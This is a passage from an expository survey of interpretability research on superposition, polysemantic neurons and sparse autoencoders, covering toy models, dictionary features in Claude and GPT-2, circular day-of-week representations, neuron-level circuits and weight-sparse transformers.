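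It is hard to test this idea directly in a real network, because nobody has the true list of its features. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained very small networks on artificial data in which they had chosen the features themselves. Their toy model squeezes a list of $n$ features, $x$, into a shorter list of $m$ numbers, $h$, and then reconstructs the original list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

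ReLU is the function that turns negative values into zero, and $b$ holds one adjustable constant per feature. Column $W_i$ of the weight table $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the loss

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the feature's importance, meaning how much an error on it costs. A real network has no such explicit weights, but some features do help it more than others. Floppy ears, for instance, matter a great deal to a network that has to tell dog breeds apart.

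Before the constant and the ReLU, the model's reconstruction of feature $i$ is

$$\|W_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j$$

The first term is the signal. The sum is interference, which comes from every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to $W_i$.

### Three features in two neurons

Elhage and colleagues found that their trained models often arranged features in regular shapes, one of which is a triangle. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, work through this case by hand. Take three features, A, B and C, and only two hidden neurons. Set $b$ to zero and place the three directions 120 degrees apart, which gives these weights:

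| Feature | Weight to neuron 1 | Weight to neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To find the overlap of two directions, multiply their entries pairwise and add the results. Every pair here has an overlap of −0.5.

Suppose only A is active, with a value of 1. The hidden neurons take the values (1, 0), and the outputs before the ReLU are 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the reconstruction is exact however strong A is.

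If A and B are both active at 1, the hidden neurons take the values (0.5, 0.87). A and B each come out as 0.5, because each receives −0.5 of interference from the other. C comes out as −1, which the ReLU clips to zero. If all three are equally active, the hidden values cancel to (0, 0), the same values as when no feature is active, so no later layer could distinguish the two cases.

These failures matter little if the features are rare. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide on only about 0.03% of inputs. If an active feature also always has the value 1 and all three are equally important, the average loss from the triangle is about 0.00015. Giving A and B a neuron each and dropping C would produce a loss of about 0.01, some 66 times as much. But if each feature is active half the time, the triangle is worse, with a loss of 0.56 compared with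 0.5 for dropping a feature.

In the table, neuron 1 changes with all three features and neuron 2 changes with B and C, so both neurons are polysemantic. Each neuron responds to at least two features however the triangle is turned. A feature affects a neuron unless its direction is perpendicular to the neuron's axis, and an axis in the plane can be perpendicular to at most one of the three directions.

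The ReLU's clipping is essential for storing more features than there are neurons. Shi and colleagues show this with an even smaller case, in which two features share a single neuron in opposite directions, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. If each feature is 1 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise, a readout with a ReLU recovers 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout recovers only half, no matter how rare the features become. When Elhage and colleagues removed the ReLU from their model, it never stored more features than it had dimensions. So if a researcher can't recover a feature from a layer using a linear formula, the feature may still be there.

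### When a feature gets its own neuron

Storing another feature lowers a model's loss, but interference between features raises it. The features' sparsity and importance determine which effect is larger. Elhage and colleagues trained models with five features of varying importance and two hidden dimensions. When the features were always active, the model gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the model stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent from 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

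The trade-off is easiest to calculate for two features and one neuron. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance $I$, and let each be active with probability $p$, always at a value of 1. Dropping the second feature costs $Ip$ on average, and dropping the first costs $p$. Storing them as opposites fails only when both are active, which costs $(1+I)p^2$. Sharing is therefore the cheapest choice when

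$$p < \frac{\min(I, 1)}{1 + I}$$

Two equally important features should share the neuron if each is active less than half the time. If the second is only a tenth as important, sharing helps only when each is active less than about 9% of the time. Above that rate, the network does better by giving the neuron to the first feature and dropping the second.

Elhage and colleagues did a fuller version of this calculation and compared it with trained networks, ten for each combination of sparsity and importance. In both, whether and how the second feature was represented changed abruptly at certain boundaries. They compare these changes to phase changes in physics. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the main results. The Redwood group added that the boundaries look quite different with other nonlinear functions, so their exact positions probably don't carry over to real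 networks.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) reaches a similar picture from a different toy model, in which features compete for a limited total capacity. A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

$$C_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. In the triangle, each feature has a capacity of $1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3$, and the three capacities add up to the two available dimensions. The most important features get a whole dimension, the least important get nothing, and those in between may share dimensions. As Shi and colleagues explain, features share dimensions in this model only if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. Kurtosis is high when a quantity usually stays near its average but occasionally moves far from it, as a rare feature does.

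Which features occur together also affects how a network arranges them. In the toy models, features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions, where they could share a dimension without interfering. Features that always occurred together tended to be perpendicular, or side by side if there was too little room. If real networks behave similarly, polysemantic neurons should tend to combine features that seldom occur together, which may partly explain why their meanings look so unrelated.

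### Room for many directions

With three directions in a plane, at least one pair must overlap by 0.5 or more, which is a large overlap. Large layers have many more dimensions, so they can fit many more directions with little overlap. A space with $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with $m$.

The overlap of two random directions in $m$ dimensions is a sum of $m$ small terms. About half are negative, so most of the total cancels, typically leaving about $1/\sqrt{m}$. With 1,000 dimensions, that is roughly 0.03, which puts the two directions within about two degrees of a right angle. Large overlaps become exponentially unlikely as $m$ grows, so a network can add a huge number of directions before any two overlap much.

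However, small overlaps add up when many features are active. In the same 1,000 dimensions, ten other active features of equal strength would typically produce interference of about 0.1, but a thousand would produce interference about as large as the signal. Shi and colleagues review proofs about how many neurons are needed to recover the active features. If a single linear readout has to work for every combination of $k$ active features, the number of neurons must grow almost as fast as $k^2$. A decoder that searches for the smallest set of features that would explain the activations needs a number roughly proportional to $k$. In both cases, the total number of features adds only a logarithmic factor. A layer can therefore have far more features than neurons, provided that few features are active on any one input.

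### What makes the neuron axes special

The basic toy model explains overlapping directions better than it explains neurons. Its hidden layer applies no nonlinear function, so it has no privileged basis, just like the residual stream. Its hidden values can be called neurons only loosely.

Elhage and colleagues next applied a ReLU to each hidden number, which creates a privileged basis, and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. When the features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature. When they were active between 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important features still had their own neurons, while the next three shared the remaining two. Below about 8%, all five neurons were polysemantic. But the hidden ReLU doesn't help with this task, and larger versions of the model learned to bypass it.

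"Toy Models of Superposition" trained a network to compute the absolute value of each feature, a task that requires a nonlinearity. Computing it exactly takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative values. With 100 features and only 40 neurons, every neuron responded to a single feature when the features were always active, and to many features when each was active 0.1% of the time. At intermediate rates the layer contained both kinds of neuron, and the neurons for the most important features were usually the ones that responded to a single feature.

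Many of these neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for a few others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from its main feature, so a researcher who looked only at those would call it monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers had seen the same pattern in real language models.

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, give a reason for features to line up with neurons that applies to brains and partly to artificial networks. Cells cannot fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. Suppose two neurons have to represent two independent variables, each ranging from −1 to 1. If each neuron represents one variable, adding a constant of 1 to its activity keeps it from going negative. If a 45-degree rotation mixes the variables, each neuron's activity ranges from −1.41 to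 1.41, so it needs a larger constant and uses more energy. The advantage of giving each variable its own neuron depends on the variables sometimes taking extreme values together, since otherwise the mixed range would be smaller.

A ReLU neuron's output cannot go below zero either, and many training methods penalise large weights or activations, which resembles a penalty on energy use. These pressures favour one feature per neuron, while a shortage of neurons favours sharing neurons between features. Elhage and colleagues attribute the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons in real networks to these opposing pressures.

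### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

A network can have polysemantic neurons even when it has enough neurons to give each feature its own. This can happen when the features' directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. For example, two features in a two-neuron network might have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere and a linear readout recovers both exactly, even when they occur together. Shi and colleagues don't count this as superposition, because their definition requires the features' directions to overlap.

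A neuron can also come to respond to several concepts by accident during training. Victor Lecomte and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity and studied it in networks with at least as many neurons as features. The starting weights are random, so for each feature some neuron happens to respond a little more strongly than the rest. If training favours sparse activations, this difference grows and the other neurons stop responding to the feature. Occasionally the same neuron starts with the strongest response to two unrelated features and continues to respond to both.

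Such collisions are surprisingly common, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. If 100 features each land at random on one of 1,000 neurons, each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a one in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron. About five pairs will therefore share one, even though about 900 neurons remain unused. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) and Shi and colleagues both treat chance collisions as an established explanation besides a shortage of neurons, although the proofs concern simplified networks.

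Bereska and Gavves also mention noise during training as a possible cause. A network that stores each feature in several neurons is less sensitive to noise in any one of them, and copies of different features can end up in the same neuron. They adopt superposition as a working hypothesis.

### Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

Polysemanticity only partly resembles what neuroscientists call mixed selectivity, though Black and colleagues equate the two. In the best-known study of mixed selectivity, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings of single neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing a memory task with sequences of objects. Many cells responded to combinations of task variables. Hu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that task variables stay readable without the individually selective cells.

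Mixing can help later neurons read combinations of variables. Suppose a task has two yes-or-no variables, which give four conditions. If each neuron responds to one variable or to a weighted sum of the two, the four patterns of activity lie in a plane, and no linear readout can separate the conditions where exactly one variable is true from the other two. Adding a neuron that responds only when both are true moves one pattern out of the plane and makes the separation possible. Shi and colleagues report that, after Rigotti and colleagues enlarged the recorded population by resampling, its activity reached the highest dimension the analysis could detect, whereas the activity of a simulated population of purely selective neurons did not.

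Mixed selectivity spreads a few variables over more dimensions, while superposition represents more features than there are dimensions. Superposition also works only if most features are absent most of the time, whereas the task variables in experiments on mixed selectivity had a value on every trial. Mixed selectivity makes combinations of variables easier to read, but Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma (2015) found that, in their models, it could make the individual stimuli harder to recover.

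### Which cause operates in real networks?

Shortage, rotation and accident could all contribute to polysemanticity in the same network, and Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model. A catalogue of polysemantic neurons can't show which cause is responsible, because each would produce such neurons. To show superposition directly, researchers would have to identify more features than neurons and read each feature from the activations to a stated accuracy. They have done this in toy models because they chose the features, but in a real network they have to estimate the features first.

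Sparse autoencoders appear to provide such a set, since they have extracted millions of mostly interpretable features from language models. Barez and colleagues caution that such methods can find interpretable features even without superposition. The researcher also chooses how many directions the autoencoder may use, so the number it finds isn't an independent count of the model's features.

There is better evidence against rotation as the whole explanation, at least in layers with a privileged basis. Bau and colleagues showed that concepts in an image network's last convolutional layer line up with neurons far more often than they would after a random rotation.

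Retraining a network from different starting weights could help show whether its neurons respond to several concepts by accident or because it has too few neurons for its features. Accidental pairings of features depend on the starting weights, so they should differ between runs. Pairings caused by superposition should partly repeat if they depend on which features occur together, as they do in the toy models.

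Elhage and colleagues base their argument that superposition occurs in real networks on patterns that the toy model reproduces. Later layers of InceptionV1 respond to rarer things than early layers, and they contain more polysemantic neurons. In language models, neurons in the first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic. That would make sense if this layer distinguishes between meanings of a single token, such as "die" in English and in German, since each such feature would be very rare. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found that early layers of language models tend to represent many features in superposition, while middle layers include dedicated neurons for some high-level features. These patterns fit the theory, but researchers knew of several of them before proposing it, so the fit is weaker support than a successful prediction would be.

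Experiments that change the number of neurons come closer to a test. Shi and colleagues describe one in which Kong and colleagues (2026) split neurons into a larger number of more sparsely connected ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. Measures of polysemanticity fell and accuracy rose, with the largest gains where the neurons had been most heavily shared. We would expect this if a shortage of neurons had been causing harmful interference. But extra neurons also make accidental collisions rarer, so the result doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

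Superposition should also make networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network fail. Many small changes along overlapping directions can add up to a large error at one output. In the toy model, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Stevinson and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test on artificial data. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, its directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In image transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the attacks followed the pattern of interference more closely as the researchers narrowed the network. However, they measured interference only at the final classification step, and adversarial examples have other plausible explanations.

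Much current research is built around superposition, but Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) extend the idea from activations to the connections between features. They consider interference in these connections a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, not just on one example at a time.

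## What replaced the neuron as the unit of analysis

If a layer stores its features in overlapping directions, most features will not line up with any one neuron, so researchers have to search among all directions, including those of single neurons. But a layer has a fixed number of neurons and infinitely many directions, and people find patterns even in random ones. Researchers therefore needed a way to pick out the directions worth naming.

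Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, wrote the assumption behind their method as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $x$ is the list of a layer's activations on one input, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is present, and $b$ is a constant. With more directions than neurons, infinitely many combinations add up to the same $x$, so the method looks for one with few nonzero terms.

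No known algorithm efficiently finds the sparsest exact combination of features in every case. Bricken and colleagues used an approximation instead. They saw its limited power as an advantage, because a more powerful algorithm might extract features that the model's own simple layers could not read from its activations.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Their approximation was a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on activations recorded from the model they want to understand. The model's own weights stay fixed. The autoencoder's first layer, the encoder, computes

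$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b) + b_e)$$

Each row of the weight matrix $W_e$ produces a score for one direction, and the ReLU turns negative scores into zeros. The resulting list, called the sparse code, is usually longer than $x$, but most of its entries should be zero. Researchers often call the entries latents, a term that does not imply that each entry matches a feature the model uses.

The second layer, the decoder, multiplies each direction by its entry in the code and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$. Training then adjusts the directions, the encoder's weights and the constants to reduce

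$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

averaged over the recorded activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the second penalises large codes, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The directions all have length 1. Without that rule, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions to match.

Suppose an autoencoder has found the three directions of the triangle in two neurons, and its encoder uses the same directions with its constants set to zero. When only A is present, the code is (1, 0, 0), and the decoder returns the original activations exactly. When A and B are both present, interference halves their scores, and the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The nonzero entries correspond to the right features, but the decoder returns only half the original activations.

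The penalty itself makes the code understate a feature's strength. If a single feature has strength $s$ and the code gives it the value $a$, the loss is $(s-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is smallest at $a = s - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9, and a feature of strength 0.1 or less comes out as 0. A larger $\lambda$ makes the codes shorter and easier to read but the reconstructions less accurate. Some newer designs avoid the penalty by keeping only the $k$ largest entries and setting the rest to zero.

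The loss doesn't measure whether a latent means anything to a person. Researchers judge that afterwards, usually from the inputs that activate the latent most strongly, and these can mislead them about latents just as they can about neurons.

### From 512 neurons to 34 million latents

Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried the method on a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion recorded activations and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail. They argued that its typical latent was interpretable, but took no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description.

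In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether this method would work on a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token. The best-known latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures as well as text, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

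To test how specific such latents were, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activations of each of four latents fit the latent's proposed meaning. It rated strong activations as fitting very well. But the researchers had chosen these four latents because their meanings looked straightforward, and the bridge latent also responded weakly to other bridges and monuments. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

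### No single list of features

These results support a modest version of "one direction, one concept", in which many directions respond mainly to one recognisable thing. Reverse engineering a whole network would need more. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and none of its units can be broken into smaller ones. Researchers had conjectured that a large enough dictionary would come close to such a set.

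Feature splitting was one reason for doubt. Bricken and colleagues had found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into three latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded characters within base64. If every larger dictionary divides concepts further, the data do not determine where to stop.

Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer of GPT-2 by adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If an added latent reduces the reconstruction error, the smaller dictionary was missing something, and if the error rises, the latent probably duplicates what was already there. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted latents mainly by how closely their directions matched. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half the size, including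 one that responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, and the larger one did more than split existing latents into more specific ones.

Larger dictionaries can also merge concepts. Suppose a model represents colour and shape separately, with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one could have nine latents, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with a single latent, which lowers the sparsity penalty. If the directions for blue and square are perpendicular and both have strength 1, two latents add 2 to the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$, while one latent along the diagonal adds $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is the same, so training can replace two simple concepts with a compound one even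 when the model represents them separately.

To look for such compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. As a check, they gave a language model descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation among the directions, and it had its own size and sparsity setting. The parts it found are therefore no more certain to be basic units than the original latents.

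In a related failure called absorption, a general latent stops responding to cases that a more specific latent covers. A latent for animals might stay at zero on the word "dog" because a dog latent's direction already includes the animal part. The sparsity penalty again favours using one latent over two. A researcher who relied on the animal latent would miss some animals and could not tell this from its top examples.

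Leask and colleagues studied only two language models, and their dictionaries were smaller than those built for Claude. They are unsure whether canonical units exist and recommend choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task.

### What the dictionary leaves out

Even a good dictionary reconstructs the activations only approximately. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance. Adding latents reduces the error by less and less. In GPT-2, Leask and colleagues measured an average squared error of 2.72 with 768 latents and 1.14 with 98,304. This 128-fold increase removed 58% of the error, and the last doubling removed only about 6% of what remained.

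The unexplained part may affect the model's predictions less than these figures suggest. When Leask and colleagues ran GPT-2 on the largest dictionary's reconstructions, it kept 98% of the improvement in prediction that the real activations give over setting them to zero. But an average over ordinary text could hide a serious loss on rare inputs. The error also complicates circuit tracing, since the best account of a behaviour may include an error term that nobody can interpret.

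### Days of the week on a circle

A third problem is that some concepts seem to need more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave a test for whether a feature with several dimensions is more than a combination of simpler ones. The feature is reducible if it can be rotated and shifted so that it splits into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together, and irreducible otherwise. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and dog breeds might be parts that are never active together.

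A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates are active together and depend on each other, since knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. Projecting the circle onto a line makes different points coincide. On a circle of the days of the week, for example, projecting onto the line through Monday and the centre puts Tuesday and Sunday at the same point.

Engels and colleagues found such circles using sparse autoencoders. They grouped latents with similar directions, then reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In one group's reconstructions from GPT-2, the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order. Other groups gave similar results for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also had circles for days and months.

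Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles representing weekdays and months to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. The researchers changed the activation at the starting day by moving its position on the circle to that of another day and setting everything else to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a question about the other day. GPT-2 also had the weekday circle but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so having a circular representation doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

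It remains unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret, and could not tell whether others were rare, had more than two dimensions, or were missed by their method.

Curved representations may explain some of the trouble with dictionaries. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, point out that an autoencoder can represent a curve either with a small, fixed group of latents whose directions span the space around it, or with many latents that each respond to one short stretch. Neuroscientists know the second arrangement from populations of cells tuned to different values of the same quantity. In practice, Bhalla and colleagues found a muddled mixture of the two, with some stretches divided too finely and others covered several times.

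When activations lie along a curve, many different sets of latents can fit it equally well, so two training runs can produce different dictionaries without either being wrong. Changing a single latent can also push the activations off the curve, which might be why steering a model by changing one latent often works poorly. On this view, the natural unit of analysis is a group of latents.

Not every point on such a curve necessarily has a meaning. Engels and colleagues found that adding "very early" or "very late" to a day shifted its representation towards the previous or the next day, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether it does in *Spokes, not a Ring*, using Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. Adding a clock time shifted a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44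 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size to those from clock times. Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the circle changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane shifted the prediction by between one and two hours.

When a sentence expressed uncertainty between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle and stayed near one day or the other. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle is better described as seven separate states. These could even be seven ordinary features that share a plane, like the pentagon in the toy model, and whose order is set by correlations in the training text. But days of the week are discrete, so the result may not apply to continuous quantities such as colour or temperature.

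### Neurons, measured in the right place

While dictionaries ran into these problems, some researchers asked whether neurons had been given a fair comparison. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, noticed that earlier circuit studies had often compared autoencoder latents with the outputs of an MLP block rather than the neurons. The neurons are the activations just before the weight table $W_2$ mixes them together to produce the outputs, which the block adds to the residual stream.

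The difference matters because $W_2$ multiplies an active neuron's value by a long list of weights and adds the results to thousands of coordinates of the stream. A circuit made of one neuron would then look like a circuit made of thousands of coordinates. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the activations do better because they form a privileged basis, which the outputs do not. This fits the contrast between the image units of Bau and colleagues and the BERT coordinates of Bolukbasi and colleagues.

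Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", and has to prefer "are" to "is". Arora and colleagues scored each candidate part by estimating how much it contributed to this preference, kept the parts with the highest scores and fixed all the others at their average activation. If $m$ is the model's preference for the right verb, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

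$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every candidate part fixed at its average. Suppose the whole model prefers the right verb by 5 points, the circuit alone by 4.5, and the model with everything fixed by 0. The circuit's faithfulness is then 0.9. They also did the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving the rest of the model running. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the preference should disappear.

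With the scoring method that most earlier studies used, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder latents. A newer scoring method, RelP, closed the gap with autoencoder latents. It replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations that match the model on the given input, then calculates each neuron's contribution in a single backward pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests. Arora and colleagues chose the circuits using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others, but the sentences came from only four templates, and agreement is a simple task.

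They also traced how the chat version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method returned 257 neurons, and they picked 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Changing the activations of any group except the one for "state" changed the model's top answer. Across 50 similar questions, altering a single neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

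A small circuit doesn't show that its neurons are monosemantic. Each of the 200 neurons could play other roles on other inputs, and the 23 neurons picked from 257 by their descriptions are little evidence about the other 234. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons to interpret easily. They call for better ways of grouping neurons and describing them automatically, and note that their code uses hardware inefficiently. Their results do undermine the argument that researchers must replace neurons with a learned dictionary to get small circuits. Neurons also have no reconstruction error, because they are part of the model.

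### Neurons that recur in different models

Another way to find meaningful neurons is to look for ones that recur in a separately trained network. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, ran the same inputs through two models and correlated each neuron's activations in one with those of every neuron in the other. They kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's best match, and called the neurons in these pairs Rosetta Neurons. The language models came from four families, had between roughly 100 million and 30 billion weights, and processed about 10 million tokens for each comparison.

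The number of shared neurons, $R$, followed a power law in the total number of neurons, $N$:

$$R = cN^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7 in both image and language models. The language models ranged from about 40,000 neurons to 2 million, a 50-fold increase. With an exponent of 0.6, the largest would have about ten times ($50^{0.6}$) as many shared neurons as the smallest, but their share of all neurons would be only about a fifth as large.

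Dravid and colleagues found very few matches when they applied the procedure to untrained networks, and the number did not grow consistently with size. This suggests that the trend is not just the result of larger models offering more candidates for chance matches.

The shared neurons were also more selective in larger models. In language models, Dravid and colleagues compared each neuron's output weights with the direction for every word in the vocabulary. In larger models, the shared neurons favoured fewer words, while the other neurons stayed unselective on average. As image models grew, another AI model classified a larger fraction of the shared neurons, and a smaller fraction of the rest, as having a single meaning. Both are rough measures of monosemanticity, but they show the same trend.

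One shared neuron responded to the programming language JavaScript. When Dravid and colleagues used it alone to pick out JavaScript from code in several languages, it scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed and mistaken selections. Another JavaScript neuron from the same model, which had no counterpart in the other model, scored 0.09. This is a single, deliberately chosen case, but it shows how closely one neuron can track a single concept.

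Dravid and colleagues explain both trends with a model in which a limited amount of cleanness is divided among features. They assume that the importance of the $r$-th most important feature is proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ greater than 1. In the model, giving a feature a cleaner neuron helps the network, but with diminishing returns, and the total cleanness available grows in proportion to $N$. As $N$ grows, the best allocation keeps making the neurons for the top features cleaner while slowly giving clean neurons to less important features. The number of features with clean neurons then grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, more slowly than $N$. The observed exponents would require a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. Dravid and colleagues did not measure $\beta$ separately, so the model explains why growth should be slower than $N$ but does not predict the exact rate.

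This partly revives the idea of "one neuron, one concept". As models get larger, they appear to contain more neurons that each represent roughly one concept, though the number of neurons that mix concepts appears to grow faster. Dravid and colleagues also caution that models may share computations that do not show up as matching neurons.

### Networks trained with few connections

Researchers can also try to build networks whose neurons are easier to interpret. Bricken and colleagues tried this by forcing most neurons to be inactive on any input, and concluded that it could not make language models fully monosemantic. Their example has one on-off neuron and four equally common features, each followed by a different word. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts that feature's word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss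 of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, or about 0.82. If it responds to two features, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though there is no superposition.

In 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. A neuron with so few connections can read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

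"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" studies language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero. It uses 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and searches for the smallest circuit that can do each one. Averaged over the tasks, the circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code. The quotation mark task needed only 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is a neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another separates double marks from single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

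Another circuit determines whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method should fail on very long lists, where the extra tokens dilute the average, and when an earlier comment contains a stray bracket. The complete model did make these mistakes, which is good evidence that it used this method.

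Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues could not scale them past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, especially in harder tasks. In early experiments, the researchers had partial success linking a sparse model to an ordinary one so that changes to a concept in the first carried over to the second.

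Researchers also dispute whether the extracted circuits are faithful, meaning that they show how the complete model does the task. Gao and colleagues found that a circuit still worked when they fixed everything else at its average, and that the model did much worse when they removed the circuit. They acknowledge that such tests are imperfect. Their search tries a vast number of possible circuits and keeps whichever performs well, and fixing the rest of the network changes the inputs to the remaining nodes. A circuit could therefore solve the task differently from the complete model.

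Later experiments with the same method suggest that this happens. In small models trained on simple stories, the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate at a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. The search used only sentences about a man and a woman, where choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second person also gives the right answer. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right about 81% of the time.

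## Finding where a function sits by damaging the network

Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by removing parts of the network. The reasoning comes from neurology. In the 1860s and 1870s, Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke each traced a language problem to damage in one region of the brain. In the standard example used by *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, damage to Broca's area impairs speaking and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding speech. The argument is that if damaging a region impairs a function, the function must have depended on that region.

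### Why two lesions are better than one

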